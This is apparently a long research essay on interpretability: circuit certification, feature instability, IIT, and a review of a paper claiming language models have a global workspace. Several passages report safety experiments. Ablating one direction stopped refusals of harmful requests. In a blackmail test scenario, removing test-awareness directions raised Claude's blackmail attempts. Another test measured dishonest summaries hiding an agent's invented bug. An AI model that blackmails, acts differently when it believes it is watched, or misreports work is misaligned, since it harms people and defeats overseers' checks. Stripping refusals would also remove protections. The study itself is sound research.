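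Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the method can match any network to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, these are that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every output if given suitable activations. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's next step, and select activations that lead to the right answer. The map itself carries out the algorithm, much as a powerful probe can compute a property that the network never computed.

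Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. Their task was to complete a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Using non-linear maps, they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A perfect score is therefore possible even when the network has learned nothing, and random-network baselines have shown the same for probes.

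Using only linear maps avoids this problem, but it means assuming that networks encode information linearly, and there is good evidence that they don't always. Researchers who make this assumption may miss a real mechanism, but if they allow any map, they will always find whatever algorithm they were looking for. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity.

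One of their results suggests that a map's complexity is still informative. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. A high score from a simple map is therefore better evidence than the same score from a complicated one, and researchers could report how accuracy changes with complexity instead of a single number. They would still have to decide how simple a map needs to be.

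### Features that change between runs

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations learned different features when they began from different random starting points. In one case, they shared only about 30 per cent of their features. The subspaces that the features span are more stable.

A two-dimensional example shows how both can be true. One autoencoder might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (1, 1) and (1, −1). The activation (3, 1) is then 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) in the first description and 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) in the second. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation equally well and cover the same plane, but they give the model different features. The preference for sparse descriptions can favor one pair of directions if most activations lie along that pair, but not if the activations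 are scattered evenly.

Ablating the whole plane removes the same information whichever autoencoder a researcher used, but the information removed by ablating one direction depends on the autoencoder. Claims about a subspace are therefore safer than claims about a single feature, though less specific.

### The distance to the nearest falsehood

Before running an experiment, researchers need to know which equally well-fitting mechanisms it could tell apart, and how many trials that would take. *The price of knowing how a network computes* answers both questions with one quantity, the information distance D*.

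A claim about a mechanism is true of some possible mechanisms and false of others. Suppose the real network is one of those that make it true. Each trial then gives some evidence against each mechanism that would make it false, and the amount is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

information per trial = average of log[P(outcome given the real mechanism) / P(outcome given the false one)]

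The hardest falsifying mechanism to rule out is the one for which this is smallest. An experimenter can choose how to divide the trials among different interventions, and the best division makes that smallest value as large as possible:

D* = max over divisions of trials, of the min over falsifying mechanisms, of the information per trial

Suppose now that the experimenter wants a certificate, a rule for when to stop and assert the claim that is wrong with probability at most α, whatever the mechanism. If the rule is sure to assert the claim eventually, the average number of trials is at least:

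minimum cost = log(1/α) / D*

At α = 0.05, the numerator is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. If the claim is that replacing some set of components changes a model's answer more than 90 per cent of the time, the nearest mechanism that would falsify it is one in which the replacement changes the answer exactly 90 per cent of the time.

| True success rate | D* | Minimum average trials |
|---|---|---|
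| 98% | 0.0513 | 58 |
| 95% | 0.0167 | 179 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | about 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 0.00014 | about 21,200 |

Halving the distance to the threshold, from 1 percentage point to half a point, quadruples the minimum sample size. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 for greater certainty raises it by only about half.

If D* is zero, some mechanism that would make the claim false produces the same data as the real one, or such mechanisms come arbitrarily close to doing so. A valid certificate can be issued at most 5 per cent of the time when the claim is false. Since the data look the same, it can also be issued at most 5 per cent of the time when the claim is true, however many trials are run. This is again the case of a likelihood ratio of 1, and researchers can calculate whether an experiment has this property before running it.

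### Breaking a tie with one recording

The researchers built a pair of networks for which D* is exactly zero. In the recurrent network, each of the four units indicates whether an odd number of the other three are on, and is correct 78, 80, 83 or 85 per cent of the time. The other network is a feed-forward chain in which each unit correctly copies the one before it 69.7 per cent of the time.

If a unit is right with probability *p*, its fidelity is 2*p* − 1, and the fidelities multiply from input to output. The product is 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 for the recurrent network and 0.394 × 0.394 for the chain, both about 0.155. In either network, the output after two updates therefore matches the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or 57.8 per cent. But integrated information, the φ of integrated information theory (IIT), is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and zero in the chain. No number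 of trials that set the input and read the output at this delay would show which network has the higher φ.

Recording one interior unit distinguishes the two networks. Even with a sensor that errs 10 per cent of the time, about 17 trials are enough to expect odds of 20 to 1, and recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. Reading the output after one update or three would also distinguish the networks, because they match only at the chosen delay.

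This pair is an exact instance of the unfolding argument. The researchers conclude that behaviour can't distinguish between such mechanisms but internal recordings can. They are right about the mechanisms, but their conclusion doesn't show that φ has anything to do with experience, which is what critics of IIT dispute.

Telling two known networks apart is also much easier than certifying that φ exceeds a threshold, which requires ruling out every network with φ below that threshold. For another four-unit network, certifying that φ exceeded about 1 bit took a median of roughly 39,000 trials, even though the researchers assumed they knew the wiring.

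When some units go unrecorded, several mechanisms can again fit all the data. In one five-unit network with two unrecorded units, the hidden units' fidelities affect the recordings only through their product. Fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 therefore produce the same data as 0.50 and 0.64, since both products are 0.32, although φ can differ. Setting one hidden unit by hand can distinguish the two cases, but recording the same units for longer cannot. Neuroscientists record only a small fraction of a brain's neurons, so this kind of ambiguity is probably common in their data.

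A claim can take many trials to certify even when it is true by a wide margin. Calculating φ means finding the cut that does the least damage per severed connection, then reporting the total damage that cut does. A tiny change in the network can make a different cut the weakest, and φ then jumps. In one family of networks, φ is below 0.273 bits on one side of the boundary where the weakest cut changes and above 0.870 on the other. On the higher side, the claim that φ exceeds 0.5 is therefore true by a wide margin right up to the boundary, but D* shrinks with the square of the distance to it. At a distance of 0.01, certifying the claim takes at least about 50,000 trials, and at half that distance it takes at least about 200,000.

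### The same accuracy from different circuits

The size of a circuit jumps in the same way. The researchers define it as the smallest number of attention heads that can carry an answer from one prompt to another. In the name-completion task, they run the model on a sentence in which Tom gives the book, then replace the outputs of some heads at the last word with those from a sentence in which Ann gives it. The replacement succeeds if the model then prefers "Tom" to "Ann", and a set of heads is sufficient if replacing its outputs succeeds on more than 90 per cent of sentence pairs.

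Ten training runs of Pythia-160m, which differed only in their random seeds, all ended with accuracies between 91 and 99 per cent. One head was enough in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. In the tenth, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads. Circuits also changed during training. In the run the researchers followed most closely, accuracy stayed above 94 per cent from step 20,000 on, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93 to 29 per cent.

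Méloux and colleagues found competing explanations that fit one network equally well. The ten runs instead show that a circuit found in one model may not describe another with the same training data and accuracy, even if nobody doubts how the first model works.

Usual practice also leads researchers to accept false claims about circuits. They tend to estimate success rates on a batch of prompts and accept whichever set of attention heads clears the threshold. In six models of GPT-2's size, when a set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure still accepted it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

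### What 220 certificates cover

The researchers then audited seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. For each task, they searched for promising sets of heads, estimated their success rates in a pilot, and registered claims that at most *k* heads are enough at a given threshold. They also predicted how many interventions each claim would take to certify. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89 per cent of these, the number of interventions fell within the range they had registered as 80 per cent likely.

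All three failures involved a 98 per cent threshold in the smallest model, where the best sets succeeded about 98.04 to 98.10 per cent of the time. If those rates are right, the minimum number of trials needed on average was somewhere between 115,000 and 730,000, and only 200,000 were allowed. So the failures are not evidence that the claims were false.

The team registered only claims that the pilot had already made likely, so a success rate of 220 out of 223 also doesn't mean that interpretability researchers are usually right about circuits. The result shows that the method can confirm true claims of this kind with a predictable amount of effort, and the predictions are more impressive than the success rate.

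Each certificate applies only to prompts drawn from a few templates, with heads replaced at the last token and the rest of the model running normally. It guarantees, with at most a 5 per cent risk of error, that some set of heads of the stated size clears the threshold, but other sets may clear it too. It shows that the heads can carry the answer, but not what they compute, so all the labels that Méloux and colleagues found for a single circuit could be consistent with it.

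Ruling out smaller circuits takes more interventions, because every smaller set of heads has to be tested and has to fail. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. The researchers determined the exact circuit size in 6 of 16 combinations of model and task. For example, three models of one family recalled capital cities almost perfectly, but the middle-sized one needed two heads and the smaller and larger ones needed three.

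They used the same method on refusals. In five models that refused between 65 and 91 per cent of harmful requests, they certified that removing one direction from the residual stream prevents refusal on more than 90 per cent of such requests. They used 120 to 200 trials per model. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent of harmful requests. A response counted as a refusal if one of 23 stock phrases appeared in its first 12 tokens, so the certificate doesn't cover whether the model gave useful help or refused in other words.

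### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness may not matter if the aim is prediction or control. Someone who wants to stop a model from refusing can use a direction that works without knowing whether another would work too. The same argument came up in a dispute about activation patching. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching a subspace can activate a normally dormant pathway and so misrepresent how the model works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations still predict the model's behaviour and let people change it.

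This is a good defence as long as the rival explanations predict the same results for everything one plans to do. The two readings of P and Q predict the same behaviour on all normal runs but different behaviour when someone changes P alone, so an engineer can ignore the difference unless they want to edit P. Safety researchers often can't ignore such differences, because they want to know how a model will behave on inputs or after changes that nobody has tried.

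Others hope to restore uniqueness with stricter criteria. One obvious criterion is to choose the smallest circuit, but in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues this still left more than one explanation. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an account that differs in other ways.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a network's internal computations already amount to an explanation of its behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This would exclude many explanations that only give the right outputs. But comparing a step such as "not both" with an activation requires a map between them, and Sutter's theorem shows that a sufficiently flexible map can make any algorithm's steps match. The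 interchange tests on XOR networks also compared intermediate steps, using much simpler maps, and still left several explanations tied. So the criterion can single out one explanation only if the allowed maps are restricted, and that restriction needs its own justification.

A precise enough question sometimes has only one answer. In each of five GPT-2-sized models trained with different seeds, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads carried the answer on more than 90 per cent of name-completion prompts, and no single head did. But the result depends on the threshold. At 95 per cent, the pair was still enough in three of the models, while the other two needed three heads. Choosing 90 per cent over 95 is a convention, with no basis in the models themselves.

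A third reply is that several explanations can all be true because they describe different levels. "The network computes XOR", "it combines 'not both' with 'at least one'" and "it multiplies these numbers" are compatible, just as a description of a program is compatible with a description of the chip that runs it. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by comparing only explanations with the same purpose and kind of simplification. Even so, some of the explanations they treat as rivals are the same algorithm with different labels, so the reply removes part of the problem.

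Some underdetermination remains even among descriptions at the same level. P's activation falls as more inputs are 1, which is compatible with the next layer using P to detect either "not both" or "neither". These two descriptions of the same neuron predict different outputs when someone changes P alone.

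## Does the reportable part of a language model's activity form a global workspace?

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), a study that raises the problems of both consciousness research and interpretability. The researchers searched Claude for activations that make it more likely to say particular words. They found that Claude also uses these activations in reasoning it doesn't write down, and they compared the activations to the workspace in global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). Their claim is about access consciousness, and they take no position on whether Claude has phenomenal consciousness.

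Neuroscientists have tried for decades to separate the brain activity behind an experience from the activity behind reporting it. Gurnee and colleagues instead selected activity for its connection with report, so this activity affects what Claude reports, as expected. It is less clear whether its other properties also follow from how they selected it.

### The Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's last step, which turns activations into token scores, to the residual stream at some middle layer. This often works in late layers. It works badly in earlier ones, where the model represents the same concept along different directions. The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference in three steps:

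1. Run the model on a piece of text, and choose a layer ℓ and a token position t.
2. Calculate how much a tiny change to each number in the residual stream there would change each number in the final layer's stream, at that position and at every later one. Mathematicians call a table of such rates of change a Jacobian.
3. Average the tables over all positions and over 1,000 texts.

This gives one table for each layer:

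J(ℓ) = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. To read an activation h from that layer, the researchers multiply it by the table and then apply the model's last step:

token scores = W × norm(J(ℓ)h)

The norm function rescales the vector, and W is the model's table for converting final activations into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. Each token also has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, which the researchers can add, remove or swap for another.

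Averaging over many texts separates an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effect in one context. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 on each of ten texts. On one of them, a question about legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 0.9. Someone who looked only at that text would label the direction "eight". Over all ten texts, the average effect is 0.3 on "spider" and 0.09 on "eight".

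*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, after which words like "legs" and "claws" ranked higher.

### The J-space

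A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its residual stream, so the J-lens vectors together can reconstruct any activation at all, and in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few of them at a time. The J-space consists of every point that one can write as

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

where each v is a J-lens vector, no c is negative, and k is usually at most 25.

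A residual stream with two numbers might have three J-lens vectors: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Combinations of all three cover the whole plane, but if k is 1, the J-space is only three rays. The activation (5, 1) lies close to the first ray, so its J-space part is (5, 0) and its remainder is (0, 1).

Every activation has a J-space part and a remainder, so the J-space is not a separate region of the network or group of neurons, despite its name. The J-space part is small. In the layers that Gurnee and colleagues measured, it explained at most 10 per cent more of the variation in activations than random directions did. They set k, the number of J-lens vectors, to 25 by adding vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

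### Naming a concept and holding it in mind

In the simplest test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before Claude answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for soccer and rugby, Claude answered "Rugby". They got similar results with other categories, such as countries and animals.

In another test, the researchers told Claude that they might inject a thought, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while it was reading their question. Claude later named the injected concept in most trials, but did not say it earlier in its response. The vector therefore made the word available without forcing Claude to say it.

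They also tested whether Claude could hold a concept in mind while doing another task. Claude had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in the lens at several layers. When Claude instead had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared at earlier layers and "seven" at later ones. When the instructions didn't mention a side task, the target words almost never appeared.

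Most of this apparently deliberate control may be priming. In a comparison in the appendix, mentioning the target with no instruction to think about it put it in the J-space almost as often as telling Claude to concentrate on it. Telling Claude not to think about it made little difference. The target appeared much less often when the researchers described it as irrelevant to the task, which is better evidence for control.

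### Reasoning through an unspoken step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can first identify the spider and then recall how many legs it has. "Spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, these replacements produced the answer that fit the new word 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

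Exchanging the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than exchanging the answers, which suggests that Claude had identified the animal before it had the number. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "eight", exchanging the animals would be a weak way of exchanging the answers, and both exchanges should start to work at the same depth.

GNWT also predicts that many processes can use the same content. The researchers swapped Claude's representation of France for that of China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to match. Across more questions and concepts, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap, such as small numbers. Claude may represent these concepts outside the J-space, or in a part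 of it that single tokens don't capture.

To test whether the J-space was special, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts without using the lens. For the report test, they recorded Claude's activations after a prompt such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. For the reasoning test, they averaged activations over prompts that implied the same unspoken concept in different ways, and again subtracted a comparison average. They then split each representation into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the report test and about 10 to 15 per cent in the reasoning test.

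| What the researchers exchanged | New concept among the top five reports | New concept's answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

These are the paper's most important controls, because they could have shown that the remainder mattered just as much. The last row also suggests that the remainder has most of its effect through the J-space. But holding the J-space part fixed keeps the old concept there while the remainder carries the new one, so the test shows only that the J-space part has more influence when the two conflict. The remainder might still contribute when they agree.

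The comparison also favours the J-space by design. The J-lens vectors are the directions with the largest average effect on certain outputs, and the remainder is what is left after removing them, so one would expect an equally large change to the remainder to do less. A stricter control would use directions that affect the output just as strongly but don't correspond to words.

### The passage that stayed Spanish

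According to GNWT, much routine processing bypasses the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages. Claude could recognise the language of each passage, but the text never named it. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while Claude read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
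| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages partway? (It did) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" ranked high in the lens about equally often in every task, so someone who had only read the activations could not have told which tasks depended on it.

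Redundancy is the obvious alternative to a split between flexible and automatic processing. The researchers changed only the activations at the question, so Claude could still pick up Spanish from the passage itself when continuing it. A second experiment is harder to explain by redundancy. Claude read text with lines of about 46 characters. When asked to continue it, Claude broke the lines in the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties, at every position, did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the line width, numbers did appear, and the same change turned the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the change turned the answer from F to S.

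The experiments show that Claude can use the same information in at least two ways, only one of which depends on the J-lens vectors. It is less clear that this is the difference GNWT predicts. Noticing a French sentence in a Spanish passage counts as automatic here, but a workspace theorist could just as easily have called it a typical use of conscious access. If the exchange had stopped Claude from noticing the sentence, that result would also have fitted the theory.

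Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a model's automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space. No experiment could then find an automatic task that needs it. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space, so the fairest test would be to have workspace theorists sort new tasks into automatic and non-automatic before anyone ran the experiment.

### Removing ten directions at a time

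In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words that Claude was about to say, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning and not directly its output. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions dropped almost to zero. Most predictions of ordinary text changed much less.

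They then tested Claude on fourteen tasks. It could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was acceptable, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. It did much worse at translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, scoring well below an undamaged Haiku 4.5. It solved maths problems better when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once, perhaps because the written steps replaced those it would otherwise have held in the J-space.

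This result fits a global workspace, but it could also arise because damage shows more easily in some tasks than in others. A multiple-choice answer stays right as long as the correct option still scores highest, even by a smaller margin, while a sonnet can go wrong in many places. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need a double dissociation, which means finding other directions whose removal impairs grammatical judgements but leaves two-step reasoning intact.

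A milder version of the ablation changed how Claude wrote about its own experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Claude normally used words of thought and feeling, but after the ablation it described its processing in a detached, mechanical way. Control disturbances of the same size had little effect. The ablation also had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of other people, such as someone opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, so the change in Claude's self-descriptions is not evidence that they reported experiences of its own.

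### Layers, capacity and ignition

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers by depth, from 0 to 100, and locate the workspace between about 38 and 92. Below that range, the lens mostly gives noise. Above it, in what they call the "motor" layers, the top tokens are mainly the ones Claude is about to produce. Several statistics change at similar depths, but all come from the lens. The researchers can't rule out that earlier layers also hold reportable content in a form the lens can't read. They call the cutoff at 92 "somewhat post-hoc" because they have no principled way to tell a workspace representation from a motor one.

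A further experiment looked for ignition, and tested the lower boundary without using the lens. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit France" and replaced the country's token vector with a mixture of two countries:

mixture = (1 − α) × vector for country B + α × vector for country A

They then measured how far the activation at each layer had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A:

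position = [h(α) − h(0)] · [h(1) − h(0)] / |h(1) − h(0)|²

The position is 0 for B and 1 for A. In early layers, it rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 until α reached a threshold, then jumped to near 1. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, individual sentences tended to be near 0 or 1. The whole activation also switched abruptly, though the J-space part began to do so somewhat sooner.

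The J-space also has limited capacity. While Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were detectable at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. When Claude read a list of animals, the J-space filled with animal names after the first few, including many that Claude had not reached yet. Once the list turned to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. The J-space seems closer to holding a few coherent topics, each spread over many tokens, than to holding 25 separate thoughts.

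### Is the parallel with the brain close enough?

Anthropic invited three responses and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, both workspace theorists, wrote one of them. They see close parallels in reportability, limited capacity, wide availability and the division between flexible and routine processing. They are especially struck that this organisation emerged in training without anyone building a workspace into the model.

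Global workspace theory accounts for more of these results together than any other reading does, but the results that would most clearly favour it are the weakest. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache complained that the team had not demonstrated ignition, and the team ran the experiment with mixed countries in response. That experiment shows that later layers settle on one of two strong alternatives, but ignition in the brain also concerns whether a faint stimulus enters the workspace at all. A network without a workspace might also settle on one country before retrieving facts about it.

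The evidence on competition for the workspace is similarly unclear. Claude could hold two concepts at the same token position, but holding one made a multi-step calculation harder. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space has limited capacity, but not that its limits are like human ones.

They suggest showing a model an image at different levels of contrast. If GNWT's account of how content enters the workspace applies to the model, J-space content should appear suddenly at some threshold, while activity in earlier layers, outside the J-space, grows steadily with contrast. A demanding second task should also keep the image out of the J-space. If J-space content instead grew steadily, the model might still have a shared store of information, but entry to it would not resemble ignition in the brain.

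Recurrence is another difference. In GNWT, signals circulating between brain areas sustain the workspace, whereas a standard transformer passes its activations through the layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache think that the succession of layers and the model's reading of its own output may partly compensate for the missing recurrence. According to recurrent processing theory, a single pass would not be conscious whatever the J-space contained, unless depth can substitute for recurrence, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest.

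Wang and Reid ran the workspace tests on the looped model Ouro and on Huginn, which repeats a core of four layers, and found workspace-like functions in both. So repeating layers does not prevent these functions, and Claude appears to have them without repeating any. These results suggest that recurrence is optional for access as these tests measure it, but they are not evidence about whether recurrence is necessary for experience.

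Dehaene and Naccache also expect critics to argue that Claude has a workspace but obviously no experience, so GNWT must be wrong. They reply that entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something. Still, they urge caution in comparing Claude to a human mind, because it lacks a body and lasting memory.

### A set, a stream or a workspace?

In the second commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

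- A **privileged set**: the model can report some representations and use them flexibly.
- A **privileged stream**: these representations also form a unified whole, for instance because shared mechanisms control what enters and what it affects.
- A **workspace**: the stream also has the structure that workspace theories describe, with specialised modules that compete to send information to it and all receive what it broadcasts.

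Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the set. They see signs of a stream but are not convinced there is one. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules, so the third claim holds only in a loose sense.

Their main doubt is that the lens selects directions that affect the model's future words, and such directions may well have large effects inside the network too. Finding that J-lens vectors are unusually influential therefore doesn't show that they form a single workspace. Some could serve arithmetic and others creative writing, each through its own mechanism, and the lens would still select all of them, just as a list of a country's most influential people would include many who had never met.

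The idea that J-space is merely a set of vectors explains the results of the report, reasoning and language tests, since each shows only that particular vectors matter. It explains less well why new topics displace old ones, or why some attention heads seem to carry J-space content in general. Gurnee and colleagues scored heads on how strongly and faithfully they copied J-lens vectors from one token position to another, then disabled the top 1 per cent. This reduced the rate at which Claude reported injected thoughts from 54 to 9 per cent, whereas disabling random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. Disabling the top heads changed Claude's next-word predictions at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

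This is some of the best evidence for a stream. But the researchers chose the heads by their typical performance across many vectors, so some heads may copy half of the J-lens vectors well and ignore the other half. Butlin and colleagues would be more convinced by heads that copy nearly all of them faithfully. It would also help to know how content gets into the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues have not worked out. There is a stream if arithmetic and storytelling enter by the same route and each affects whether the other can enter, but only a set if they enter by separate routes and don't interfere.

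Huginn provides a reason to keep the properties separate, because it passed one test of reportability and completely failed another. Wang and Reid found that it put content it had computed itself into words 98 per cent of the time, but in 97 attempts it never reported a concept they had injected. Ouro could report injected concepts. Wang and Reid attribute this to training, since Ouro's developers trained it to produce a readable prediction at the end of every loop. The two models differ in other ways too, so that explanation is tentative.

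The lens may also miss a stream that exists. It has one vector per token, so "dog" and the French "chien" count as separate items, and "blackmail" has no single vector because Claude's tokenizer splits it into more than one token. If the real workspace consists of concepts, the J-space only roughly approximates it, and estimates of the workspace's capacity could be too high or too low.

### Working memory without the theory

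Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He expected something like the J-space for reasons unrelated to brains. A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to store the 7 somewhere. If many parts of the network may need the same concept, it is efficient to store it along the same direction each time. Because models often eventually output the word for a concept, this direction will tend to align with that word.

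Nanda is persuaded that models have such a working memory and that the lens gives rough access to it. The memory explains the unspoken spider and why one swap changes answers about both a country's capital and its language. It doesn't imply ignition or competition between unrelated contents. A large network could hold many intermediate results at once without interference. He was surprised that instructions to think about something worked, and has no good explanation of how. He takes no strong position on whether the memory is analogous to a global workspace, and considers that the least interesting of the paper's claims.

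He and two colleagues repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He says that the core claims replicated, but the individual results were uneven:

| Test on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing a reported concept | Weak but positive |
| Holding a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared across languages | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Exchanging the answer worked better than exchanging the hidden step |
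| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model, as Nanda suggests. The result on two-step questions is more informative. Suppose a network represents Paris as "French" plus "capital city". Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it could combine the two without identifying France as a separate step. Exchanging France for another country would still change the answer, because it would change the "French" part. The timing of the exchanges counts against this explanation in Claude but not in Qwen. A successful exchange is therefore weaker evidence of an intermediate step in Qwen than in Claude.

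Nanda raises a similar doubt about a safety experiment. Claude read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Gurnee and colleagues removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which they took to represent Claude's recognition that the scenario was a test. Claude then said it was in a test in 3 per cent of responses, down from 71, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They concluded that recognising the test had helped to restrain it. Nanda notes that the ablation may only have stopped Claude from writing such words, and that what a model has already written strongly affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect. Blocking the same words in the output without changing the middle layers would help to separate the two explanations.

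### Does selection by reportability make the theory untestable?

Erik Hoel, co-author of the Kleiner-Hoel dilemma, thinks the study shows how little a theory built on reportability can explain. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he says the lens measures "smeared reportability" because it averages the effect of activations on output. He argues that a theory that identifies consciousness with whatever is reportable is strictly dependent, and so untestable.

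Hoel also suggests explanations of the other results that don't require a workspace. Broadcast may just mean that later layers are more likely to use reportable information, and ignition may just mean that the model has settled on an interpretation. He also points out that Gurnee and colleagues found much of the same structure with the logit lens, which measures closeness to output more directly. This finding is fairly neutral between the two views, since the logit lens, though cruder, should also detect much of a workspace if there is one.

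His objection explains why J-lens vectors control reports, and perhaps why they have such wide effects, but not everything that depends on them. The claims about function could have failed when tested. He asks how reportability could fail to involve reasoning, but a network could easily have kept "spider" in directions that only its leg-counting components used, with no tendency to make it say "spider". The remainder would then have carried most of the effect in the reasoning test. The selection also didn't guarantee that exchanging Spanish for French would change the choice of author and leave the language of the passage alone.

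Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether, if Claude reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to say different things when interrupted would change what it does when uninterrupted. They stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks and trained it to write reflections on honesty and other principles. In a later test without interruptions, Haiku had to summarise work containing a bug that an agent had invented, and its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 related words raised the score to 0.22, but made no difference to a model without the training. Nanda thinks various other theories could also have inspired this experiment. The ablation is better evidence for the J-space than the improved behaviour is, since training on honest reflections might have made Haiku more honest through many mechanisms.

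Hoel's objection is much stronger against an inference to phenomenal consciousness. Suppose "orange" ranks first in the lens while Claude denies having thought of any fruit. Workspace theorists could say that Claude was conscious of the orange and misreported it, or that the lens had detected something outside the workspace. If they can give either answer after every mismatch, no mismatch can count against the theory. They would need to say beforehand which signs of being in the workspace they would trust over a report.

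Hoel also disputes the evidence from the layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the geometry of the J-lens vectors divides into three fairly sharp blocks of layers, which Gurnee and colleagues treat as stages before, during and after the workspace. Hoel considers this one of the few findings that reportability doesn't guarantee, except for the upper boundary, which he thinks the researchers imposed. He cites someone else's analysis of open models, many of which can do multi-step reasoning, in which the three sharp blocks are missing. He cautions that this analysis is early and not an exact replication. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some of the layers made them look sharper than they are. Nanda found two or three overlapping bands in Qwen instead of a single workspace block.

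If those open models pass the causal tests, the blocks are not necessary for the functions, and defenders of the workspace can drop them as an auxiliary assumption. Their account would then make fewer predictions that distinguish it from Nanda's working memory. If models without the blocks fail the tests of flexible use even though they reason equally well, the blocks would mark a real difference in how models reason. Hoel could then ask why only the models with the blocks should be considered conscious, when both kinds of model converse so similarly.

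## Which methods from consciousness research carry over to AI interpretability?

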